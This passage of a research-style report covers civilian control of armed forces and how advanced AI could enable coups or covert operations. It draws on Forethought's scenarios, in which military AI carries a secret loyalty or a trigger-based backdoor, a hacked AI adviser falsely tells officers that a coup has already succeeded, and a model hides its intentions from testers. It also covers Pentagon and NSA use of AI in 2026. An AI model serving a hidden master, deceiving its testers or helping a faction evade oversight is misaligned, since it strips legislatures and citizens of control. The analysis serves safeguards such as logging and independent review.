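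The soldiers had the weapons to clear the chamber but did not do so. Their commander, Kwak Jong-keun, testified that Yoon had told him to drag the members out and that he had not ordered his soldiers to do it. Yoon denied giving the order. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it attributed the assembly's quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and partly to the passive conduct of soldiers and police. Slow compliance usually weakens civilian control, but here it gave the legislature time to act.

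In *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups*, Grewal (2024) lists self-coups that failed because the army would not help, including Guatemala's in 1993 and Peru's in 2022. But he argues that weak, apolitical armies are the most likely to go along with a president, because they have learned to follow civilian orders. In 2021, Tunisian soldiers obeyed President Kais Saied's order to shut down parliament. A general told Grewal that calling the order unconstitutional would itself have meant interfering in politics.

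### Rival forces and political officers

Rulers who fear a coup often divide their armed forces so that no commander can take power alone. In a 1999 study, James Quinlivan described how the rulers of Iraq, Saudi Arabia and Syria kept a second army near the capital, chose its members for loyalty, and had several security agencies watch everyone, including one another. Scholars call the use of rival forces counterbalancing.

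The political scientist Erica De Bruin has tested whether counterbalancing works, using data on security forces in 100 countries. In *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), an article based on 16 case studies as well as statistics, she found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who used it. This was mainly because rival forces gave some soldiers a reason to resist. Members of a presidential guard, for example, may lose their jobs or worse if the president falls. The difficulty plotters had in coordinating with so many separate forces mattered less.

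However, De Bruin's book found that counterbalancing did not deter coup attempts and that the risk of one was higher in the following year, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*. Regular soldiers may resent the money and favour that a rival force receives. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), De Bruin writes that a coup attempt is more likely to become a civil war when several forces can fight over the outcome. She also told Hamilton College, in *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, that counterbalancing can encourage repression of civilians and make an army worse at fighting, so it does not free a ruler from the guardianship dilemma.

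Some dictators instead place loyal political officers inside ordinary units to report suspicious behaviour. Matthews (2022), in *Don't turn around, der Kommissar's in town*, studied dictatorships from 1950 to 2010 and found that political officers were very good at preventing coup attempts but not at stopping one already under way. Because they are scattered among the units, they are more likely than a presidential guard to hear about plots, but they cannot fight as a group the way a guard can. Both methods depend on people noticing a plot or deciding to resist it.

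### Armies with more machines

Nobody has data on armies that have replaced most of their soldiers with machines. The closest test is *How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022), which measures how many armoured vehicles each country's army had for every 100 ground combat soldiers. The figures for odd-numbered years come from a yearbook of the world's armed forces, and those for the years in between are averages. The study uses a logarithmic scale, so an army's first few vehicles count for more than the same number added to a large fleet.

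The data cover 6,153 country-years (one country observed for one year) from 1979 to 2019, and 155 of them, or 2.5%, included a coup attempt. The main analysis estimated how the risk of an attempt changed with mechanization, after allowing for military spending, wealth, population, type of government, armed conflict, protest campaigns and the time since the last coup.

| Armoured vehicles per 100 soldiers | Estimated chance of a coup attempt in a given year |
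|---|---|
| None | 3.5% |
| About 3 (more than three-quarters of the sample had) | 1.8% |
| The highest level in the data | About 0.6% |

Armies that were more mechanized attempted fewer coups, contrary to what the guardianship dilemma implies. Choulis and colleagues considered several ways armoured vehicles might affect coups. If coups are battles, vehicles should make them more attractive, since tanks are powerful and can reach the presidential palace quickly. New equipment might instead make coups less likely by keeping officers content. Huntington advised new democracies to "give them toys", meaning modern tanks, aircraft and electronics that would please officers and keep them busy.

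They preferred an explanation based on Singh's coordination game. Plotters have to prepare in secret, so they can't be sure who will join them, and a wrong guess is much more dangerous when both sides have tanks. Tanks also make surprise harder. Armies usually keep them outside the capital, people notice them on the road, and crowds can block them in narrow streets. In Turkey in 2016, civilians stopped many tanks from leaving their bases. Senior officers also know roughly how many vehicles each unit has, so plotters find it harder to exaggerate their strength.

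The statistics fit this explanation but do not prove it. More mechanized militaries still had fewer attempts when the researchers held military spending constant, which counts against the idea that officers were simply happy with bigger budgets. But tanks may please officers more than other things that cost the same. The study found no link between mechanization and whether an attempt succeeded, so vehicles seem to affect only the decision to try.

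An army's level of mechanization changes slowly, so the result depends heavily on comparing one country with another. Countries also differ in ways that are hard to measure, and rich, stable ones tend to buy more tanks. The result held when the researchers tried many other controls and when they used a model that let coup risk influence mechanization. But mechanization did little to improve forecasts. In ten rounds of testing on data the researchers had kept aside, the model averaged 0.822 with mechanization and 0.817 without it, on a score where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In three of those rounds, the model did better without mechanization.

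### Would the result hold for machines without crews?

Even the armies in this study with many vehicles were made up mostly of people. An army with three vehicles for every 100 soldiers still has crews, mechanics and many infantry. The study compares soldiers with more equipment to soldiers with less, so it can't show what happens when machines replace soldiers. But it is possible to examine whether the reasons behind the result would still apply.

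Uncrewed vehicles would probably weaken officers' fear of killing comrades. The officers Singh studied held back because a mistake could lead soldiers of the same army to shoot one another. If the first clash were between uncrewed vehicles, a failed coup would destroy expensive equipment but might kill few people, and plotters could decide the risk was worth taking. People could still be killed, since the machines might have to attack guards or a crowd.

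Whether plotters could keep the advantage of surprise would depend on the kind of machine they used. An uncrewed tank is as big and loud as any other tank. Small armed drones could be stored inside the capital and launched without a column of vehicles on the road, which would make them more like infantry. Choulis and his co-authors suggest that infantry may be better suited to coups because it is harder to detect, and they mention plotters in Ghana in 1966 who used infantry to attack the president's residence for that reason.

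Plotters would also need fewer people to join them. In the model by Baker and his co-authors, if the harm from failure is three times the benefit of success, a coup works only if it needs no more than 25% of the potential participants. Suppose machines reduced the share a coup needed from 40% to 20%. A plot that would have collapsed could then succeed, even if officers were no more disloyal or willing to take risks than before. These numbers are invented, but any technology that lets plotters manage with fewer supporters tends to make a coup more likely to succeed.

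AI's effect on officers' ability to judge who is stronger is harder to predict. Officers can count a rival unit's tanks and guess whether its crews will fight. With uncrewed weapons, they would also need to know who can give the machines orders and who can switch them off, and this control could change in minutes if someone altered the access codes. The uncertainty might deter cautious plotters, but it might also make a false claim of control easier to believe.

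The government would also lose some of its defences. De Gaulle could bypass officers and appeal directly to their conscripts, but with uncrewed vehicles he would have had to reach the operators or whoever could shut the vehicles down. Counterbalancing with rival forces would also be less effective because, as De Bruin found, it works mainly by giving soldiers a reason to resist. A rival force's drones would still be useful if its own people controlled them, but much less so if the plotters could disable them from a central system.

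The mechanization result is therefore weak evidence that uncrewed forces would make coups rarer, and most of these changes would make coups easier. How much easier depends on how many people are still needed to arm and repair the machines and authorise their use, and on who commands those people. If they belong to several organisations with different commanders, plotters still have to guess who will cooperate. If they all work for one command, its leaders may need to persuade only a few dozen people whom they chose themselves.

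## What could advanced AI let a faction do that it could not do before?

Officers who act without permission usually need other people's help, such as tank crews and pilots for a coup, or analysts, programmers and accountants for something smaller. The fullest account of how AI could replace these helpers is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They consider takeovers by company executives and heads of state as well as by officers, and assume AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. Nobody has staged a coup of this kind, so they rely on scenarios and comparisons with ordinary coups.

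### Loyalty and unequal access

The special forces in Seoul in 2024 had the weapons to clear the parliamentary chamber but held back, which machines might not have done. An AI system has singular loyalty if its developers openly build it to obey one person or a small group above the law and the institution it serves. Developers could build such a system without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country facing a dangerous rival buys robots to replace soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which they should obey when the two conflict.

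A rebel commander would no longer have to persuade any soldiers if the unit's machines obeyed anyone with the commander's login and never checked whether the defence ministry had approved an order.

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it is secretly disposed to serve someone other than its apparent users. Forethought thinks company executives are the most likely to create secret loyalties, because they control how AI is developed, but it also lists government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries as possible creators. Once AI that is secretly loyal to an executive is doing the company's research, the AI can build the same loyalty into the next generation of models. An intelligence agency that adapts a model on its own closed network might have a similar opportunity, though on a smaller scale.

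Exclusive access means that a few people can use much stronger AI than anyone who might check them. It could arise for respectable reasons. Forethought expects developers to withhold the most dangerous abilities from the public for safety, while military leaders and heads of state demand access to them on national security grounds. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, also expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and perhaps never to release some of them. A legislature could then have to question an agency whose AI was a generation ahead of its own.

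Better AI may not be enough by itself for a coup. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said the most obvious use of exclusive access to such AI would be to get advice on deploying loyal machines. He said it was "a lot less clear" whether a leader could stage a coup without those machines.

### Four routes to a military coup

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. Three of them require armed forces that already use large numbers of fully autonomous weapons.

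| Route | What must exist first | How the plotters gain control |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty command structure | Autonomous forces in service | The machines openly obey one person, even against the law |
| Hidden loyalties | Autonomous forces in service | The machines secretly obey someone outside the chain of command |
| Hacking | Autonomous forces in service and a large lead in hacking | The plotters take over some machines and disable others |
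| Secret build-up | A large lead in weapons research and automated factories | The plotters make a force of their own |

Davidson told AXRP that controlling 10% of armed robots might be enough for a coup if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. This follows from Singh's theory that a coup succeeds when nobody expects anyone else to resist. Robots designed to stand still when it is unclear who is in charge would leave a determined minority unopposed, even though designers might think this the safest choice.

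Armed forces could buy machines with a faulty chain of authority even though they care a great deal about reliable command. Forethought accepts that they would be cautious, but expects a war or the threat of one to rush them. It also points out that today's military AI simply follows instructions, and that human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. Commanders may not want machines that judge for themselves whether an order is legal, and plotters could use AI to write a convincing legal justification for their orders. Reliable command also doesn't guarantee civilian control, because a machine that always obeys its general is reliable from the army's point of view even if the general disobeys the minister.

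Officers would find it harder to arrange hidden loyalties, because they rarely build the systems they use. They would need their own training team or an ally at the supplier. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish a sophisticated secret loyalty, in which a model secretly serves someone in every situation, from a basic backdoor, in which it misbehaves only when triggered, for example by a particular phrase. They consider basic backdoors already feasible. In an experiment they cite, 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models of very different sizes.

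A faction might need only a backdoor, since it could supply the trigger itself when it was ready to act. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that someone could make autonomous weapons avoid targets with a certain visual marker. Rebel troops could then paint the marker on their vehicles.

The main objection is that armed forces would test the machines before using them. In 2025 Forethought conceded that models trained to deceive their users did so crudely, and that a developer would struggle to add a secret loyalty to a prominent system without colleagues noticing. But if AI took over more of the development work, fewer people would be in a position to notice. The testers might also have weaker AI than the developer, or start looking only after a secret loyalty had passed through several generations of models.

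Hacking suits an intelligence agency or a cyber command, which already employs hackers and may know its own side's systems well. But to seize an army's machines, it would have to break into many different systems at about the same time, while defenders used AI to find and fix the flaws it needed. Forethought argues that one developer's AI might design most of a country's military systems and reuse much of the software, so a few flaws would give access to many of them. The plotters could also succeed by disabling their rivals' machines, which is easier than commanding them. Hacking still depends on a large lead over the defenders, and the plotters could not be sure they had one until they tried.

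Secretly building a private army looks like the least likely route for officers. It has always taken many people a long time, and a factory needs materials and power as well as designs. Forethought imagines AI automating both the design and the manufacture of weapons, and a senior officer abusing procurement rules to assemble a personal guard. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that this route depends heavily on what superintelligent AI could do. Officers also need it less than a company executive would, because they already command armed units.

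### Would robot armies work?

A broader objection applies to all four routes. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, the security scholar Jon Lindsay argues that automation succeeds where institutions have made a task orderly enough for it. He says machine learning makes predictions, which are useful only with good data and human judgment about what matters. A forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much someone minds getting wet. Wars provide poor data because each is different, and people disagree about their aims. Lindsay concludes that fully autonomous robot armies "may be simply impossible".

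The computer scientist David Parnas resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on President Reagan's missile defence programme. He objected that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before it had to work. Military software became reliable, he wrote, only because people kept repairing it in the field, and programmers sometimes flew to ships by helicopter to do so. Plotters planning a coup with robots could not rehearse it in the capital either, and they would need technicians at hand when something broke.

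A coup is a smaller problem than a war, though, because it may last only a few hours and the plotters know the buildings, the roads and the guards' routines. But staff in Seoul blocked the corridors with furniture and crowds in Turkey stopped tanks from leaving their bases, and training data for that kind of resistance is hard to collect. Some of Lindsay's argument is out of date. In 2023 he called artificial general intelligence "still just science fiction", and models have since become far more general. His and Parnas's arguments about testing and repair have held up better.

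Lindsay's theory is less reassuring about operations short of a coup. He expects the most bureaucratic military work to be the easiest to automate, including administration, logistics, personnel and intelligence analysis. An agency that wanted to run an unauthorised programme or mislead a minister would mostly need that kind of work.

### Corrupting the adviser

In one of Forethought's scenarios, military officers stage a coup without robots by hacking an AI adviser. The army relies on AI for strategic advice, and although several companies supply it, most personnel use the best product. Some senior officers, including the few people cleared to use the most advanced hacking tools, become convinced that the civilian government is about to compromise national security. They break into the adviser and make it tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support in the armed forces and has effectively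 succeeded. The plotters then secure the main government buildings and meet no serious resistance from the military.

This is the modern equivalent of seizing the radio station, except that each officer would see the advice privately. The plotters would therefore have to rely on each officer assuming that colleagues had received the same message. Officers are more likely to assume this if everyone knows that the whole force uses the same system.

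An AI adviser would also have information that a newsreader lacks. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) describes AI models' access to classified data, restricted networks and cleared staff rising sharply within six months. With that information, a corrupted adviser could steer a colonel towards a coup without recommending one, by sending a false but detailed account of where neighbouring units were and whom they supported.

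Officers could check by telephoning one another or turning on the television, and a message that suddenly endorsed a coup would make many of them suspicious. Loyal commanders might also order their units to stop using the system. But checking takes time, and officers decide which side to join in the first few hours. If the plotters also had access to the military's communications, they could interfere with the calls. The scenario is least plausible if the armed forces use several advisers that draw on separate information, because the plotters would have to corrupt all of them or explain why the advisers disagreed.

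A faction that takes power still needs people to run the country. Davidson gives the example of a military regime in Ghana that returned power to civilians after widespread discontent. Forethought argues that strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' jobs. Replacing them would require machines that can do physical work as well as office work, so this is further off than the corrupted adviser.

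### Running a secret programme with fewer people

Most unauthorised operations have needed the help of people who could expose them, as a sergeant did when he reported General Lavelle. An AI agent could do much of these people's work, such as translating intercepted calls, writing the software to collect more of them, managing a front company's accounts and drafting a misleading summary for a minister.

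The effect on secrecy can be large. Suppose, as in the earlier example of operations that nobody has discovered, that each participant has an independent 2% chance of exposing the plan. With n participants:

chance that the plan stays secret = 0.98ⁿ

A plan with 100 participants stays secret about 13% of the time, and a plan with ten about 82% of the time. In the earlier example based on Feaver's theory, the unit obeyed only if its chance of detection was above 20%. That unit would obey if the plan needed 100 people, since the chance of detection would be about 87%, but would go ahead if it needed only ten, since the chance would fall to about 18%.

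Real leaks are not independent. Participants may encourage one another to speak or frighten one another into silence, and an investigator who catches one can question the rest. Plotters who replaced most participants with AI would keep their most trusted colleagues, which makes a leak less likely, but each of the ten who remained would probably know more of the plan than a clerk among the original 100. The smaller group would be as likely to leak as the larger one only if each member had an 18% chance of exposing the plan, nine times the original figure. Project Coast shows that a large programme can stay secret for years if most participants see only their own part.

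AI could not do all of a faction's physical work. It could not have carried shellfish toxin into a storeroom or occupied the heights at Kargil. Using AI also means depending on outsiders. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) notes that states increasingly rely on commercial suppliers for computing power, models, data systems and interfaces. The suppliers' engineers, invoices and network records could expose an operation, much as private aircrews exposed Iran-Contra.

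These traces would help most against a faction that tried to train its own frontier model. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027, which is hard to hide in a budget. Using an existing model costs far less. An agency may already have the chips and a contract for lawful work, and a few hundred extra requests a day would not stand out. An agency running an open-weight model on a closed network would not need the supplier's cooperation.

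Logging may be the better safeguard. The two CIA officers who kept the toxin wrote almost nothing down, but an AI system can record every instruction it receives. If independent reviewers had a 30% chance of noticing the ten-person operation in the logs, its chance of staying secret would fall from 82% to 57%, and the unit in the example would no longer go ahead. The reviewers would need an 84% chance of noticing it to make the ten-person plan as risky as the one with 100 people.

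How likely overseers are to notice misuse depends on who holds the logs and what the logs contain. The NSA's overseers learned of its unapproved searches only when the government told them. A faction could turn off logging on a system it ran, or split an operation into requests that each looked routine. Forethought acknowledges that some misuse becomes visible only over many sessions and may resemble legitimate work, so it recommends that reviewers compare the logs with each user's duties.

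### Shaping what civilians see

Officers and officials already strongly influence which options reach a minister. AI would let a small staff prepare many more plans, each with its own maps, cost estimates and legal advice, and then present a selection that made its preferred plan look moderate. The staff could also use AI to anticipate the minister's objections and prepare answers. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the US National Defense University, describes AI as a means for armed forces to acquire, filter and act on operational knowledge. A faction that controlled the filtering could influence a minister's decision without giving any false information.

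Suppose a defence staff wants approval for a raid. It could tell the model to assume that the enemy will not retaliate, withhold an intelligence report to the contrary, and ask for three options. The minister would see polished, consistent analysis, and nothing in it would be false if the assumption appeared in an appendix. In Lindsay's terms, the staff's judgment would look like a prediction.

A serious objection is that civilians could use AI too. A minister with no military training could ask a model to explain a plan, find its weakest assumption and suggest alternatives. Generals have long had an advantage because they understand the technical details, and AI could reduce that advantage considerably. McCauley (2026), in *Promise or Peril?*, expects AI to change how leaders prepare for war and decide whether to fight, and there is no reason the change should always favour officers.

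Whether civilians can use their own AI model to check military advice depends on what data the model can access. A better model is of little use if the armed forces hold the classified data and decide which files to share. A minister seeking a second opinion may also unknowingly use a system that the defence staff configured, and so get an answer based on the same assumptions. A legislature with its own model, its own access to the data and staff who could question both would be much harder to mislead.

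### Acting before anyone can approve

Pakistan's prime minister received his first detailed briefing on the Kargil operation after the soldiers were already in place. AI could make it easier to present leaders with a finished operation, because planning would take hours instead of months, leaving less time for rumours to reach the capital. A cyber unit might choose its targets, write its attack software and carry out the attack in one night.

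Leaders would also have less time to think. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a thought experiment in which the past century's events happen ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President John F. Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. The president's brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. The thought experiment is about the pace of technological change, but an officer could exploit the same weakness by rushing a president.

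Faster planning has limits, however. Even if officers can plan a naval operation in an hour, the ships still need time to get into position. A government can also require that a weapon stay locked until a higher authority releases it, however quickly the staff can plan. This rule is easiest to keep for attacks that a country chooses to make, and harder to keep for missile defences, which may have only minutes to respond, and for the protection of computer networks.

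For those cases, leaders would have to approve the conditions for action in advance. Officers could then interpret the conditions for themselves, as Lavelle did when he decided that North Vietnam's radars were always "activated against" his aircraft. If an AI system applied such an interpretation automatically, one officer's reading could lead to dozens of strikes before anyone asked about the first. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) warns that miscalculation and unintended escalation become more likely as AI influences choices that people used to make. Afterwards, it could be hard to tell such a mistake from a deliberate attempt to exceed an order.

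### Watching the overseers

The CIA needed several people to search the Senate's files in 2014, and they disagreed afterwards about what their director had told them to do. Reading everything that an oversight committee wrote would have taken many more people. Suppose that 20 committee staff send a total of 2,000 messages a day. At a minute per message, reading them would take more than 33 hours, so an agency would need at least five people working eight-hour days. Any of them might object to spying on a legislature. An AI model could read the messages, summarise them and pick out the ones that mentioned a particular programme.

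Forethought argues that governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let them watch far more people. An agency could use it to work out which of its employees were talking to inspectors, which questions a judge was likely to ask, or which senator was losing interest in an inquiry. It could then prepare answers or move files before anyone asked for them.

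The agency would still have to obtain the messages, and that can leave evidence. Researchers found traces of Pegasus on Mexican phones, and technical records helped the CIA's inspector general reconstruct the searches of the Senate's drives. But an agency could also use AI to learn a lot from material it already holds lawfully, such as visitor lists, document requests and messages on its own network, which would leave no spyware to find. Overseers could also use AI to look for suspicious patterns in an agency's records, provided that the agency did not run the AI system.

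### What AI could do by late 2026

In April 2025 Forethought wrote that all three of its risk factors depended on AI far more advanced than anything then available. Progress since then has been uneven, but it has been fast in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic developed in 2026, could carry out multi-stage attacks and could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Anthropic at first restricted it to its own staff, a small group of customers and partners that would use it for defence. This was cautious, but it also gave a few organisations stronger hacking tools than everyone else, as Forethought had predicted.

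Attacking ordinary software still falls far short of taking control of an army's weapons. It is closer to what the plotters in the adviser scenario would have to do, because they would need to break into only one system.

By 2025, early studies had found AI to be nearly as persuasive as the best humans. Davidson described one of them to AXRP from memory. AI wrote comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. It looked into each person's background and made up an emotional life story to suit, and its comments ranked in or near the top 1% for persuasiveness. The study was unlikely to be published, because letting AI pose as a human broke the forum's rules. A minister may be harder to persuade than strangers online because ministers have advisers to consult, but an agency would know far more about its minister than the researchers knew about the forum's users.

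AI was also doing more of the programming at the companies that build it. Stix and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code. By December 2025, according to Banerjee and Aarne, AI was writing all the code contributed by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. The more of this work AI does, the fewer people see each step of a model's development, which makes hidden loyalties more feasible. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models still lacked the awareness and skill to scheme for a hidden master, but thought they might gain both in the near future. A model with both would also be harder to test, because it could hide its intentions from the testers.

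AI's skill at strategic planning is harder to assess. Davidson expected it to develop later than skill at coding or mathematics, because a developer can check a proof automatically but may wait years to learn whether a political plan was good. No test comparable to those for persuasion has shown that AI can plan a seizure of power better than an experienced general.

Robots that could replace soldiers did not yet exist. Armies used armed drones and other uncrewed weapons, but people still guarded the buildings, repaired the equipment and made up most of the units that a coup would have to win over or keep in barracks. A faction therefore had no robot army to take over, as three of Forethought's routes required, and lacked the automated factories needed for the secret build-up. It did not need such robots to corrupt an adviser, mislead a minister or run a small programme in secret.

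## How much do armed forces and intelligence services rely on AI now, and who checks them?

A faction could most easily corrupt an AI adviser, or hide a small secret programme among routine requests, in an organisation whose staff already use AI all day. By late 2026 the US armed forces were becoming such an organisation. No public evidence shows that a faction has used AI to escape civilian control. But AI has spread through the Pentagon much faster than the means of checking it, and in 2026 an American intelligence agency used a model from a company that the agency's parent department was trying to shut out.

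### General-purpose models for defence staff

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives about 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI models. It started with Google's Gemini. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the addition of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August. In the first two months staff mostly used the platform for research, documents, spreadsheets and job descriptions, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’*.

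James Mazol, a senior research official, told a conference in September 2026 that about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when the second Trump administration took office. By the time of the conference, 1.7 million had used GenAI.mil, and about 500,000 of them seemed to use it almost every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the higher figure from another official. The 1.7 million and 2 million figures can't both be right unless the officials counted differently.

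Heavy use of AI doesn't always mean deep reliance on it. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes with a private AI subscription at home replaced four hours of work on government systems. The official could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an inbox. Others evidently could build agents, since the Pentagon had announced in April that staff had made 100,000 of them. Another official refused to look at any work the team had not run through AI at least once.

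Mazol also said that the Pentagon would put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks and into special access programmes, which admit only people specifically approved for each one. This matters more for civilian control than the number of users, because a special access programme already has few members who could object to an operation, and AI could allow it to operate with even fewer.

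The Pentagon also uses AI for the paperwork that Congress relies on to check it. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that a report to Congress that used to take 200 hours of staff time could take five if AI drafted it, according to Fortune (2026). The number of reports that Congress requires from the department rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, so officials have good reason to want help, and Congress may get its reports sooner. But fewer people will read the underlying papers closely, so fewer may notice and report wrongdoing. Sergeant Franks, for example, complained about General Lavelle's air strikes because he had to help write the false reports.

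### Maven and the war in Iran

Maven began in 2017 as a project to find and identify objects in images and video, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The company Palantir makes the current version, the Maven Smart System. It searches material from satellites, drones, data brokers and social media for people and objects of interest, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. The armed forces used Anthropic's model Claude inside Maven to analyze targets faster and simulate battles. By September 2026, more than 100,000 people used the system, according to Harper.

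The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

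The Minab strike shows how hard it can be to find out afterwards what an AI system contributed. The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The strike was part of a war the president had ordered, and nobody has shown that it was unauthorised. But an officer who steered a target list for private reasons could benefit from the same uncertainty about the AI's role.

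A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, though many officers worked at once and each may have had much longer to consider a target. Even so, witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), expects that people will be unable to supervise everything military AI does and will have to trust it. He recalls that American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. People were involved in both decisions, but automation made it harder for them to understand what the system was doing. An officer's approval therefore establishes who is responsible for a strike but does not show that the officer could check the reasons for it.

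In February 2026 Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Michael later called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, because the Pentagon would fall behind if the model's developer did. Relying on one model would also help plotters like those in Forethought's scenario, who corrupt an AI adviser that most of the army uses. By September the Pentagon had moved Maven and about 90% of its classified AI work to other companies' models, according to Vincent. Plotters would now have to corrupt more models, but they might not need to corrupt any if they could alter the data that Maven supplies to all of them.

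### Frontier models in intelligence work

Intelligence agencies collect far more than their staff can read. David Imbordino, who heads cybersecurity at the NSA, said in September that the agency was looking at using AI to "triage so much more" of what it collects, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). He expected AI to shorten work that takes analysts days or weeks. Michael said that, for example, an analyst who can review 1,000 satellite images might review a million with AI.

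A shortage of computer chips has limited intelligence agencies' use of AI. They keep their classified networks separate from the internet, so they can't simply rent ordinary commercial computers. In May 2026 the CIA and NSA could not fully test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT because they lacked the right chips, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The White House had secretly approved a request for $9 billion to buy more. Congress still had to agree, although the administration was already moving $800 million from other purposes. Unlike a free trial of Clearview, a purchase this large gives legislators a chance to ask what an agency wants the chips for.

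Britain's intelligence services have also used frontier models. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview through the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The NSA's own access to the model led to a dispute in the United States about who was in charge.

### The NSA and Mythos

In February 2026 the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, moved to cut off Anthropic after the company refused to drop limits on how the military could use its models. The Pentagon, led by defence secretary Pete Hegseth, then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a category usually reserved for companies linked to foreign adversaries, and ordered military contractors to remove the company's software from their work for the armed forces.

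Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April to only about 40 organisations. Axios reported that month that the NSA was one of them. One of its two sources said others in the Defense Department were also using the model. Most organisations with access were searching their own systems for weaknesses, but it was unclear what the NSA was doing with it.

The White House was discussing government agencies' access to Anthropic's Mythos. When agencies asked whether they could use it, the Office of Management and Budget (the president's budget office) said it was looking into the question, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. One administration official said Anthropic's talks were progressing with the White House but not with the Pentagon, and claimed that every intelligence agency used the company's products. Another official accused Anthropic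 of using fear to win friends in government.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the NSA had access to Mythos while the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian body that helps protect American networks, did not. The White House rejected Anthropic's plan to extend access to about 70 more companies, partly because officials doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*.

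By late May, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had authorised the NSA to keep using Anthropic's model, US officials told the New York Times. Anthropic and the government were completing a classified contract under which the NSA would not use the model on Americans' data. The contract left out the words "any lawful use", which the Pentagon had demanded.

In June the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company pulled back its newest models. Some NSA analysts learned that they would lose access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The agency may still have been able to use earlier versions. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

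In August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said publicly that the agency wanted "access to all the models". By then the NSA was using versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. In September Michael said the rest of the Pentagon would soon finish removing Anthropic from its classified systems.

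### Was the NSA defying the Pentagon?

From May, the NSA seems to have had valid approval to use a product its parent department had condemned, because the approval came from the White House, which stands above the defence secretary. Officials attributed the decision to Wiles, who cannot command the NSA herself, so her approval counts only if she acted for the president. They did not say what he knew. Still, an authorisation that officials describe to reporters is very different from the private hints that General Lavelle's superiors gave.

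It is harder to judge whether the NSA had approval in April, when it was already using the model while other agencies were still asking the budget office for permission. The NSA may have gone ahead before anyone above it had decided, or it may have had permission that nobody reported. The published accounts don't say whether Hegseth knew or objected, and none alleges that the agency hid anything from him. The reach of the Pentagon's ban is also uncertain, because a federal judge temporarily blocked part of the government's action against Anthropic.

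Divided leadership best explains what happened in April. The Pentagon wanted to punish a supplier whose product the White House wanted. Feaver's model assumes a single principal, so it doesn't fit a case where one part of the executive bans a tool while another negotiates to get it. After Wiles's decision, the NSA's use of the tool became a tolerated exception to a ban that still applied to most of the department. The NSA may have been defying the ban in the first few weeks, but there is little evidence of this.

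The June restrictions also count against the idea of an agency beyond control. When the administration acted against Anthropic, some NSA analysts lost a tool they were using. But export controls on a company would not have taken away an open-weight model running on the NSA's own computers.

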